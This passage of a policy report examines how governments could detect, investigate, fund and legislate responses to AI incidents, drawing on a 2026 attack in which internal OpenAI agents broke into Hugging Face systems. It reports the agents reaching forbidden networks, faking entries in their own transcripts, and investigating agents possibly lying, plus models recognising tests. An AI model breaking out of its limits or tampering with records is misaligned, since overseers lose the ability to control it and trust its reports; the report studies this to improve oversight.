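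The second phase begins when the company discovers an incident. The company must notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary. In the third phase, which Ortega calls "hardening defences", the agency examines the model and the company's documents to find the cause. It can then require every relevant developer to fix the weakness, including those that haven't had an incident.

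This definition is useful because it includes near misses and settles beforehand most of the argument over what counts as an incident. But a company could reduce what it has to report by making vague or modest claims, so someone in government would need to read the case before release. The agency might also receive hundreds of trivial reports for each serious one.

A bigger problem is that the proposal covers only publicly released models. An internal prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so the regime as written could have missed it. Ortega notes that the same approach could in principle cover internal use, and the events of summer 2026 are a good reason to extend it.

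If the law had covered internal models, and OpenAI had claimed that its agents stayed isolated from each other during tests, the alert of 27 June would have weakened that claim. The agency would have received notice by 28 June, 13 days before the main attack began, but its officials might not have understood the alert any better than OpenAI's own staff did.

### Reporting deadlines

Rules in the European Union, California and New York already set deadlines for some incidents (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

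| Rule | Deadline | Which incidents | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case | Proposal only |
| EU code of practice | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding law |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breaches | As above |
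| California's SB 53 | 24 hours | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Safety incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

When the clock starts can matter more than how long the deadline is. OpenAI told the public one day after it found evidence of its own role, which is quick enough for every rule in the table, but 24 days after the alert of 27 June, which is too slow for all of them. A reporting law should say which signs start the clock. One could be an agent reaching a network it isn't supposed to reach, even if the staff on duty think this is harmless.

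California's 24-hour deadline would have been little help in the Hugging Face case because nobody's life was in danger. The EU's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches seems more relevant. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which may make a company's lawyers less reluctant to send the report.

The sooner a company has to report an incident, the less it can usually say about it. After 24 hours, it may know only that an agent did something strange and that a server is offline. A government could ask for one page within a day and a fuller account within a week or two, and make clear that it won't punish honest mistakes in the first report.

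### Legal powers or the company's consent

Someone then has to check what the company reports. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the usual model for a permanent investigator. Its staff can go to the site of a plane crash, demand records and compel witnesses to testify. Airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts, but the board writes the analysis. It can only recommend changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides which ones to require. In Ortega's scheme, one agency would both investigate and decide which changes to require. That would save time, but the agency would have a reason to be lenient when its own rules had failed.

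The outside review of the Hugging Face attack needed OpenAI's consent. METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the disclosure, and three researchers started work at the company's offices that evening. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A new government agency would have struggled to start that quickly with similarly skilled people.

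The terms limited the review to seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents worked together and whether they tried to hide what they did. They excluded much of what a government would want to know, including whether the safeguards were effective, how far the intrusion reached and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. The researchers also didn't study how the misbehaviour arose in training.

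OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, except the general terms of the review. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. It also says that the researchers worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. One reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested that the law should force companies to accept investigators after incidents above a set severity.

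The researchers also saw only what OpenAI chose to share. During their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. On the third, they received a much broader set of nearly 1,200, which partly overlapped with the first. Each return visit led them to revise the report significantly. An investigator with legal powers could have demanded the larger set on the first day.

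Legal powers wouldn't have solved every problem. Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had AI agents do much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that they made mistakes and tended to accept the attackers' view of events, and it couldn't rule out that they had lied. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the attacking agents had faked. All the fakes the researchers found were small and easy to spot, but the agents had been practising. Investigators of an AI incident may therefore have to check whether the AI tampered with the records, a problem that air crash investigators rarely face.

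A government could use both methods. It could keep a contract ready with outside experts, who would start within days, while a permanent body secures the evidence and takes on the questions the company would rather leave out. The ministry that runs the power grid needs basic facts within days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower first inquiry could establish them sooner.

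### What RAND recommends

In a RAND study, Somani and colleagues examined how developers and governments would detect, escalate and contain a loss-of-control incident. They found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and independent evaluators had checked little of this work.

The study recommends that governments and companies agree on what loss of control is and how to detect it. Developers should write down whom to call and when, hold regular exercises, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. Governments should consider compulsory reporting, protect whistleblowers and keep track of large computing resources. The study also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of a lot of resources before anyone notices.

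The events of 27 June fit this diagnosis. OpenAI's monitoring worked, and the staff on duty identified the right test during the incident, but they decided to let it run. OpenAI now says it is writing triggers based on severity and specifying who can stop a test. It announced this almost 13 months after RAND published its study. A government that sets its own thresholds won't have to rely on each company to learn this from its own incident.

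### US preparedness since 2024

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping control, a foreign theft of a powerful model, and a user getting around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They noted that the National Preparedness Report, the government's review of its readiness for disasters, didn't cover risks from AI.

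Their ten recommendations include regular interviews with AI companies' employees, a hotline whose staff would recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors based inside the companies, as at nuclear plants. They also want a dedicated emergency unit and written plans with clear triggers. In their loss-of-control scenario, some employees are worried about a new system but don't know whom in the government to call. A hotline would be a cheap way to fix that.

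By December 2026, parts of this list existed in weaker forms. The White House accord provides for outside auditors, but only voluntarily. The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents. The Super Intelligence Force might become the emergency unit if the president gives it that job. There is still no general federal law requiring AI companies to report incidents, although the revised FRONTIER Act would expand reporting, according to Lau and colleagues.

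The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus may also become a rapid-response group for Congress. Its members plan to draw on contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, whom they could start calling on the first afternoon without waiting for a new law. However, their contacts at the company responsible would have an incentive to give a flattering account. The caucus might help most by asking everyone involved the same five questions and publishing those that remain unanswered.

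### China's emergency framework

China has started from the system it already uses for natural disasters and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law has four phases: officials try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for early signs, rescue people and limit the damage, and rebuild afterwards. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention.

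In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services, which produce text, images and similar material. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. The guidelines also recommend automatic monitoring of what users put into a model and what comes out, and ask companies to assess their own response after an incident. The severity levels are an attempt to set the thresholds that RAND found missing elsewhere.

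These guidelines have gaps too. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's current AI rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. The guidelines apply to companies that provide AI services, so they might not cover an internal test like OpenAI's. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make each developer commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model passes a dangerous threshold. These measures belong to the first two phases, and Zhang and colleagues compare them to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. Officials would still need to know how to investigate an agent that had already escaped.

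### What exercises have tested

CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, held two tabletop exercises on AI-related security incidents with companies in 2024. It used them to write a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and the government should share information. The exercises mainly tested cooperation after a cyber incident, a more familiar problem than an AI agent that nobody can stop.

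Researchers have also worked through scenarios on paper. In the one by Wasil and colleagues, tests show that a new system is becoming dangerous, but the developer uses it anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor will get ahead. The evaluators can't tell whether the system is lying to them. Ortega applies his own regime to an invented case of AI-assisted phishing. Such scenarios can reveal a missing telephone number or an unclear responsibility. But because their writers decide how everyone behaves, the scenarios can't show whether real officials would make the right decision in an emergency.

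A harder exercise could use the record of 2026. Officials would first get only what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June, then the discovery of 5 July, and the organisers would note when someone orders a halt or calls another agency. Half the teams should instead get a false alarm, such as a broken router with a few suspicious coincidences. Without the false alarms, officials could do well by blaming an AI agent for every failure.

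## How can a government move money within weeks?

A government can redirect a few million dollars within days and, if the legislature agrees, spend billions more within about two weeks. Hiring engineers, obtaining computers and getting inspections working takes much longer. After the hypothetical blackout, the energy ministry could look for money in the places below, listed roughly from fastest to slowest.

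| Route | Who decides | Main legal limit | Usual time | A real amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending within an existing purpose | The agency | The purpose the legislature set | Days | At most $10 million a year at the US testing centre |
| Reprogramming and transfers | The agency and its department, often after notice to Congress | Thresholds and caps in the spending laws | Two weeks to two months | $3.8 billion moved by the Pentagon in 2020 |
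| Standing contingency fund | A minister or the president | The event must fit the fund's rules | Days to weeks | About $100 million paid into a US cyber fund over five years |
| Supplemental appropriation | The legislature | Whatever the new law says | One week to several months | $40 billion in 2001 |
| Next annual budget | The legislature | The yearly timetable | A year or more | About $2.7 billion proposed for CISA in 2027 |

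Congress can sometimes approve new money faster than many agencies can move money they already have. In 2001, it approved $40 billion within three days of the September 11 attacks.

### Money an agency already has

An agency can pay for something its budget doesn't name if the expense is necessary for a purpose the budget does name. *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* (Riccard and Fiorentino, 2023) explains the test that US auditors use: the expense must contribute to the purpose, no law may prohibit it, and no other part of the budget may already cover it. The federal centre that tests AI models could therefore put its staff to work on the blackout agent the same afternoon. But the centre has only $10 million a year, and presumably most of that already pays for people and computers.

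The next step is to take money from something else. Reprogramming moves money within one budget account, and agencies may generally do it unless a law restricts them. A transfer moves money between accounts and requires specific legal authority. Congress often demands advance notice of both. In recent years the Commerce Department, which runs the testing centre, has had to give 15 days' notice before moving more than $500,000 or 10% of a programme's money, whichever is less. Agencies under the same spending law also had to submit their 2026 requests by July, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. A blackout in August would have come after that deadline.

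The US Defense Department can move far more money. In 2020 it moved $3.8 billion to build barriers on the Mexican border, which used 63% of its combined transfer limit for the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities*. That implies a limit of about $6 billion. A civilian ministry might do best to ask the military for help in the first month.

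### Funds that already exist

The Disaster Relief Fund is the main US account for disasters. A state governor normally asks for help, and the president decides whether to declare an emergency or a major disaster. The money doesn't expire at the end of the year, but the balance can fall quickly. It was about $30 billion at the end of December 2025. In February 2026, funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapsed, and the fund lost access to $22.5 billion of temporary money. Roll Call's *Disaster relief fund threatened as partial shutdown takes hold* (2026) put the expected balance at $9.6 billion. A week later, officials expected payments to reduce it to just below $5 billion, according to Everett's *FEMA disaster relief fund nearly empty, officials say* (2026).

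The lapse ended on 30 April. A later budget record, OpenOMB's *Disaster Relief Fund*, shows $47.5 billion of resources for the 2026 financial year, but much of that was already going to earlier disasters. When the fund runs low, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) stops paying for long-term repairs and keeps the remaining money for saving lives. It did this for 55 days in 2024 and delayed about $9.5 billion of work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026). The response to an AI incident in September would have to share the fund with hurricane relief.

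The blackout also probably would not count as a "major disaster", which US disaster law defines as a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. Presidents have read the term broadly enough to include COVID-19, which cost the fund about $47 billion in the 2020 financial year, so an AI-assisted pandemic might well qualify. A blackout fits more easily under "emergency", which covers any occasion when the president decides that federal help is needed. But emergencies draw on a much smaller part of the fund, for which the White House budget office had approved about $893 million in 2026. The law also limits help to $5 million per emergency unless the president finds that more is necessary and tells Congress.

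The city might get generators and heated shelters this way, but the fund wouldn't pay engineers to check whether other grids that use the same model are safe. The help can also be slow. After floods in July 2026, some Texan local governments waited more than six weeks to hear that they would get any, and FEMA eventually refused aid to individuals, according to Texas Public Radio's *FEMA won’t help Texans after July 2026 floods* (2026).

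The Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, created in 2021, is a closer match. Under the U.S. Code, the homeland security secretary can make its money available by declaring a "significant incident" after consulting the national cyber director. The incident must be likely to cause demonstrable harm, such as to the economy, national security or public safety, and other funding must be insufficient. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it. The fund can pay for finding intruders, analysing malicious code and replacing damaged equipment, in private companies as well as in government.

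An agent that broke into hospital computers would probably qualify for the fund, and so would the blackout agent, because it took a system away from its operators. Using a chatbot to design a pathogen would not qualify, because it would not endanger a computer system. The fund also mostly excludes military and intelligence systems.

The main weakness of the US Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund is that it is small. Congress provided $20 million a year from 2022 to 2026, and $50,000 of each instalment goes to the department's inspector general. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* shows this deduction for the last instalment. If none of the money had been spent, the fund would hold $99.75 million, usable until September 2028. By comparison, the WannaCry attack alone cost Britain's health service £92 million.

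The UK Contingencies Fund is more flexible. The Treasury can use it to advance money to a department before Parliament has voted on the spending, and the department repays the fund after the vote. The fund has no list of qualifying events, so an AI incident could count, but the need must be urgent. An entirely new service usually also needs a bill that has passed its second reading in the House of Commons. The fund is normally limited to 2% of the previous year's authorised spending, or about £10.6 billion in early 2020. In March 2020 Parliament raised the limit to 50%, or about £266 billion, for one year. The limit has since returned to 2%.

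### Emergency money from the legislature

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush asked for $20 billion. Congress approved $40 billion on 14 September, and he signed the law four days later. He could use the first $10 billion at once after consulting congressional leaders, and the next $10 billion 15 days after sending Congress a plan. The last $20 billion needed a second law, which he signed in January 2002.

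Congress was similarly generous at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The White House asked for $2.5 billion on 24 February 2020, about half of it taken from other programmes. Eleven days later the president signed a law that provided $8.3 billion. A small standing fund is useful during such a wait, and the health department could draw on a $105 million reserve for infectious diseases.

The request that followed the nationwide flight stoppage of November 2026 has gone much worse. In September, Transport Secretary Sean Duffy had asked for $30 billion for air traffic control, on top of the $12.5 billion Congress provided in 2025. The day after the stoppage, he said he wanted $50 billion (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Admin Requests $50 Billion Following Air Travel Fiasco*). He sent the formal request three days later, when officials still couldn't explain the failure, according to Gulf News' *US transport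 chief defends flight halt, seeks billions for aviation upgrades*.

Legislators from both parties first wanted to know the cause and what had happened to the earlier money. The law firm Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) cites reports that the department had spent only $1 billion of it. Two senior Democrats said that $9.1 billion was unspent, which would mean the department had spent $3.4 billion. The department replied that it had allocated all of the money. These figures may measure different stages of spending, because an agency can assign money to a project long before it pays anyone.

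At a hearing on 2 December, Senator Tammy Duckworth complained that a "page-and-a-half letter" wasn't a plan, as Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Duffy, Facing Skeptical Lawmakers, Defends $50B Request for Air Traffic Control*. Her own estimate of the cost was $48 billion, close to the $50 billion Duffy requested. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected to spending about $10 billion of the money on airport terminals. Duffy promised a detailed breakdown and schedule. Steptoe thought the money was unlikely to be in any funding bill before the end of the year.

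People needed help immediately in 2001 and 2020, whereas Duffy wanted to pay for years of construction. A ministry could avoid part of his trouble by asking for two sums, a small one for the emergency and a larger one once investigators know the cause. But the second request would come when fewer people are paying attention, so the ministry might put both sums in one bill and make the larger one depend on the investigators' findings.

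### Waiting for the annual budget

US agencies start preparing a budget more than a year before it takes effect, and it is often late. The 2027 financial year began on 1 October 2026, but by 30 November none of its 12 spending bills was law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. A stopgap law funded the government until 11 December. Such laws mostly continue last year's spending and usually don't let agencies start anything new, so an inspectorate for AI agents would have to wait.

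Exceptions to a stopgap are called "anomalies", and they can be a fast way to add money to a bill that has to pass. In late November the White House sent Congress a list that included missile defence, the Artemis moon programme and a provision on hemp products (CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*). If an AI incident happened that week, a ministry with one clear paragraph and a defensible figure could try to get its request added to the list.

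The annual budget still matters, because emergency money runs out and few good engineers will leave a permanent job for a post that may end in eight months.

### Why money is not yet capacity

Turning new money into working inspectors can take months. US federal agencies take about 100 days on average to hire someone, and a high-level security clearance can take several months more. Large contracts usually require competitive bidding. An office that tests AI models also needs computing power and access to the models, and developers control that access. Experience is even harder to buy. CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since January 2025, and Mother Jones points out that a bigger budget won't bring back their knowledge.

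Suppose a testing office with 30 staff and a budget of $10 million suddenly receives another $200 million. Assume that:

- ten recruits start each month from the fourth month, and each costs $25,000 a month;
- the office can buy $1 million of extra computing a month under its existing contract, and $6 million a month from the seventh month under a new one;
- its current outside evaluators can do $500,000 of extra work a month, and new contracts add $5 million a month from the seventh month;
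- secure premises cost $2 million by the sixth month and $10 million by the twelfth.

The table shows how much of the new money the office would have spent, in millions of dollars.

| | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits | 0 | 1.5 | 11.3 |
| Computing | 3 | 6 | 42 |
| Outside evaluators | 1.5 | 3 | 36 |
| Secure premises | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 4.5 | 12.5 | 99.3 |
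| Total with preparation | 26 | 65.5 | 155.3 |

Without preparation, the office spends about 2% of the money in three months and half of it in a year. In the last row, the office has negotiated the new contracts beforehand, so they begin in the second month, and 20 reserve staff start on the first day at the same cost as recruits. It then spends five times as much in the first half-year as it would without preparation. The rates are invented, and a real office should use its own.

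Even the prepared office might spend the money badly. Thirty people would have to supervise tens of millions of dollars of outside work while training newcomers. After a year the office would have 120 permanent staff, half of them there for six months or less. If the law also made the money expire after a year, managers would be tempted to sign whatever contracts they could in the last month. Whoever requests $200 million should therefore also request several years to spend it, or else request less money.

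### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, shows how quickly a government can buy something that doesn't exist yet. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. By April the health department had promised development money to Johnson & Johnson and Moderna. On 15 May President Trump announced the full programme, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021.

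The programme's managers backed six vaccine candidates instead of trying to guess the best one. They chose two candidates for each of three technologies, so that one scientific failure wouldn't ruin the programme.

| Developer | Approximate US commitments by mid-August 2020 | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $2.0 billion | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | $2.5 billion | 18 December 2020 |
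| Johnson & Johnson | $1.5 billion | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | None |
| Sanofi and GSK | $2.1 billion | None |

These commitments come to about $11 billion. Some of the money paid for research, trials and factories, and some guaranteed a purchase. Pfizer's contract of 22 July was only a commitment to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. Pfizer paid for its own development and would get the money only if regulators authorised the vaccine and the company delivered the doses.

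The programme saved time mainly by doing steps in parallel that companies usually do one after another. Moderna and Pfizer began their large trials on 27 July, and manufacturers made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, they would have thrown its doses away. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November, and vaccinations began on 14 December. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released about 64 million doses. Two of the six vaccines it backed never won US authorisation and one came very late, but a few billion dollars was little compared with the cost of another month of the pandemic.

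Three conditions made this possible. Researchers knew the target, a protein on the surface of the virus. Earlier work on related coronaviruses had taught them how to stabilise that protein, and messenger RNA technology had been in development for decades. The regulator had also set a clear test of success, which was that a vaccine should prevent disease in at least 50% of recipients, compared with a placebo.

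Some purchases after an AI incident would meet these conditions. For example, a government could order protective masks or new control equipment for water utilities and check whether they work. A method that guarantees an AI agent will never deceive its operators would not meet them. Researchers disagree about how to approach this problem, and nobody has a test that would show that a supplier had solved it. A model might pass a test because it recognised that it was being tested. The government could still fund several competing lines of research, but it couldn't sensibly promise $2 billion on delivery without being able to define what the supplier must deliver.

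### Project BioShield's anthrax vaccine

The US government had tried a purchase commitment before, with a much worse result. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress created Project BioShield in 2004, with $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medicines against biological and other attacks. That November the health department signed the project's first large contract, agreeing to pay VaxGen $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen was a small company that had never brought a product to market.

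The government would pay VaxGen only when it delivered the vaccine. The vaccine proved unstable, the regulator stopped a planned trial in November 2006, and the government cancelled the contract the next month. Auditors later found that the government had awarded the contract when the vaccine was at a very early stage and important manufacturing problems were unsolved. VaxGen had accepted unrealistic terms, and nobody had settled at the start what evidence the vaccine would need before doctors could use it in an emergency.

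Payment on delivery protected taxpayers from most of the loss, but the government had lost two years and had no vaccine from the deal. It had also signed only one large contract for a new anthrax vaccine. In December 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which can pay companies for reaching intermediate steps. That agency later signed many of the Warp Speed contracts, so the staff and legal powers were in place before COVID-19. AI safety has no such purchasing body, and a promise to buy an unproven safety tool would be more like VaxGen's contract than Pfizer's.

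### What to arrange beforehand

The cyber fund's rules let the homeland security secretary sign standby contracts with private incident responders before any declaration and pay for them from the fund. The government could do the same for AI by agreeing on prices and security rules with, say, three evaluation groups and two computing providers. The contracts should let the government use a second provider if the first one's model caused the incident.

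A new fund could open when a defined event happens, such as an AI agent interrupting an essential service for more than six hours. Officials would then argue about whether the event had occurred rather than whether it was serious. The definition also needs to cover some unforeseen incidents, because the next one may not involve an agent or a listed service.

Recruiting reserve staff would be the cheapest preparation. Forty engineers at universities and companies could get security clearances now, train for three days a year and agree to come when called. Many of the best candidates work for AI developers, so the government should also record which developers each person may not investigate.

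Paperwork can also delay money. In November 2022 the White House budget office required the department to submit a final operating plan and then wait five business days before it could use the cyber fund's instalment for the 2023 financial year (OpenOMB, 2022). An agency can write such a plan before an emergency. It can also keep a costed proposal that lists what it would buy with $20 million, $100 million and $500 million, and update the prices every six months.

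Rocky Campione, a former chief information officer of the US energy department, has called for an AI innovation fund that would quickly pay for small projects to see what works (MeriTalk). The fund would be for cyber defence rather than emergencies, but it would leave agencies with tools and suppliers they had already tried.

### Does a flexible fund weaken legislative control?

Legislatures control governments partly by authorising their spending, and a fund for unspecified AI emergencies would give away some of that control. A president could call competition with China an emergency and use the money to subsidise a favoured AI company.

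The border barrier shows this worry is reasonable. Congress had approved much less for it than the president wanted, so the administration used the Pentagon's flexibility to shift money between purposes to get more. Defence rules require congressional committees to approve some of these shifts in advance, but the department doesn't regard that requirement as legally binding, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019).

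Distrust is also high because of claims that the second Trump administration illegally froze or withheld money. The Government Accountability Office has opened 39 investigations into these claims, according to Steptoe. Democrats who will soon control the spending committees are likely to insist on limits to "pocket rescissions", according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). In these, the president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the year that it expires before Congress has to answer. An AI fund could therefore fail because a president refuses to spend it, and a law that only prevents overspending wouldn't help.

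A good design would limit both dangers. The cyber fund requires the secretary to decide personally, notify Congress immediately, publish the declaration within 72 hours and report on the spending within 180 days. The 2001 law released money in stages and withheld half of it until a second vote. An AI fund could combine these rules. For example, the minister could spend $20 million at once and another $80 million after sending the legislature a plan, and anything more would need a vote. The law could also let an independent investigator certify that the triggering event had happened, so that a minister who wanted to keep the fund closed would have to explain why in public.

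The objection is valid for large funds with vague purposes, and a government shouldn't ask for one. It is much weaker against $20 million for named uses. If a legislature refuses even that, it may have to approve a far larger sum in the week after a disaster, with almost no time to read the bill.

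## How can a government use or change the law within weeks?

A government can use some existing powers against a dangerous AI model within days, but legislatures wrote most of them for other purposes, such as trade or war, and these powers leave large gaps. A new law can pass within weeks if someone has already drafted it and few people object. But a law that moves that fast may pass without anyone checking whether it covers the event that frightened people, and one of the main US bills of 2026 may fail to cover it.

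### What US law already allows

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market without any new law, by putting export controls on them. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of one of the models, Fable 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls before the end of the month.

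This was quick, but it stopped American users only by accident, since a company that checked passports could have kept serving Americans. Export controls also wouldn't clearly stop a developer from testing a model on its own computers in the United States, which is how the Hugging Face break-in began.

Other US statutes have gaps too. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad and the transactions must involve a foreign interest, so it would work better against a Chinese model than an American one. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to prioritize government orders and provide information. After the hypothetical blackout, the president could use it to get new control equipment for the grid ahead of other customers. President Biden used it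 in 2023 to require developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order. The act is meant to get things made, and nothing in it clearly lets anyone order a company to stop.

The Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close or take over wire communications during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers disagree about whether this includes the internet, and no president has tried to use it that way. Cutting off a data centre might contain an AI agent, but it would also disconnect any hospital that stores its records there. A president who acts without a statute may lose in court. Harry Truman seized the steel mills without one in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

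An ordinary search warrant may be more useful than any emergency power against copies of an AI agent that have already spread. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete attackers' malicious code from hundreds of privately owned servers without asking the owners first. The FBI could try the same against an agent, but only on computers in the United States, and only if investigators know where the copies are.

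Often the developer will agree to switch its model off. The gaps matter when it thinks the government is wrong or fears losing customers to a rival.

### Emergency regulations in Britain

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. It lets the government make emergency regulations that do almost anything an act of Parliament could do. The government can use this power only if an emergency is happening or about to happen, the need is urgent, and existing law is too slow or too weak. Emergencies include serious damage to human welfare from a loss of energy, water, money, transport, communications or health services. A blackout in Manchester would therefore qualify before anyone had proved that AI caused it. The regulations could order the grid company to disconnect its agent and order British data centres to stop running the model.

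Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them. Even if approved, the regulations lapse after 30 days, although the government can make new ones. They can't amend the Human Rights Act or ban strikes, and in practice they can't stop a data centre abroad, such as one in Virginia. An alarming test result would probably not be grounds for making regulations unless it showed that serious damage was about to happen.

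Ministers didn't use these powers even for COVID-19, relying instead on a 1984 public health law and a new act. Officials would therefore have no precedent to follow in an AI emergency, and should at least write some model regulations now.

### EU powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

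These are the clearest existing powers in the three jurisdictions to take a model off the market, but they may be slow. The Commission must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, though it can shorten this in urgent cases. The act also excludes military and national security uses, and it mostly leaves out research and testing before a model goes on sale, so it largely wouldn't have covered the unreleased prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. A recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

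### Moving a finished draft

Britain's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. They could move quickly because officials adapted a flu pandemic bill they had already drafted after an exercise in 2016.

The US Congress can be nearly as quick. The House can suspend its normal rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and prevents floor amendments, but the bill then needs a two-thirds majority. The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent, so a single senator can stop it. These routes therefore work only for a bill with hardly any determined opponents.

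A draft also needs someone powerful to push it. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, 126 days after its introduction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, its sponsor, says Congress could pass it before the new members arrive in January. If it doesn't, he will be in a better position next year, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November. The FRONTIER Act faces a further hurdle because it went to two committees at once, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

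### The chip provisions in the defence bill

The annual US defence authorisation bill is a must-pass bill, so members of Congress try to attach other measures to it. After a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping China get restricted chips, they pressed for export controls from three bills. The Chip Security Act would crack down on smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Senate's version of the defence bill already contained all three, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

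The provisions had not passed by 4 December. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, had accepted them on 3 December and was the last leader whose agreement was needed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). That was 35 days after the scandal broke. Leaders still had to release the final text, both chambers had to vote on it, and the president had to sign it. The provisions were likely to become law, since Congress has passed this bill every year for half a century.

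The same route had failed a year earlier. Nvidia and the White House got Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers first. Trump also wanted the 2025 bill to override state AI laws, but Congress left that out too, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*. The final text was more than 3,000 pages, and few members can have read it all, which helps small provisions survive, including bad ones.

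A must-pass bill helps only if one is due soon. If AI agents caused a blackout in January, the next defence bill might be eleven months away. The bill can also stall. On 14 July, a motion to start debate on the Senate's version of the FY 2027 defence bill got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats opposed it, and their leader cited the size of the budget and Trump's military actions involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

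The government acted faster here by using existing powers. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November, 18 days after the story broke, to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later, it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

The chip bills also differ in how well they address the scandal. The Chip Security Act deals with the suspected smuggling. Senator Pete Ricketts cited Megaspeed in support of the Match Act too, although that bill is about chipmaking machines. The bill may be a good idea, but the scandal was a weak argument for it.

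Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, uses a 1998 law as a warning. After reports that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress used the defence bill to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without any American parts. The former congressman voted for the measure but now thinks it hurt the American satellite industry. Congress took about 14 years to let the president relax the rules.

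His comparison with chips is less convincing. He blames export controls for the rise in Huawei's AI chip shipments in China, which reached 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But China had already been trying to make its own chips, so we can't tell from the rise how much the controls contributed.

### State laws and pre-emption

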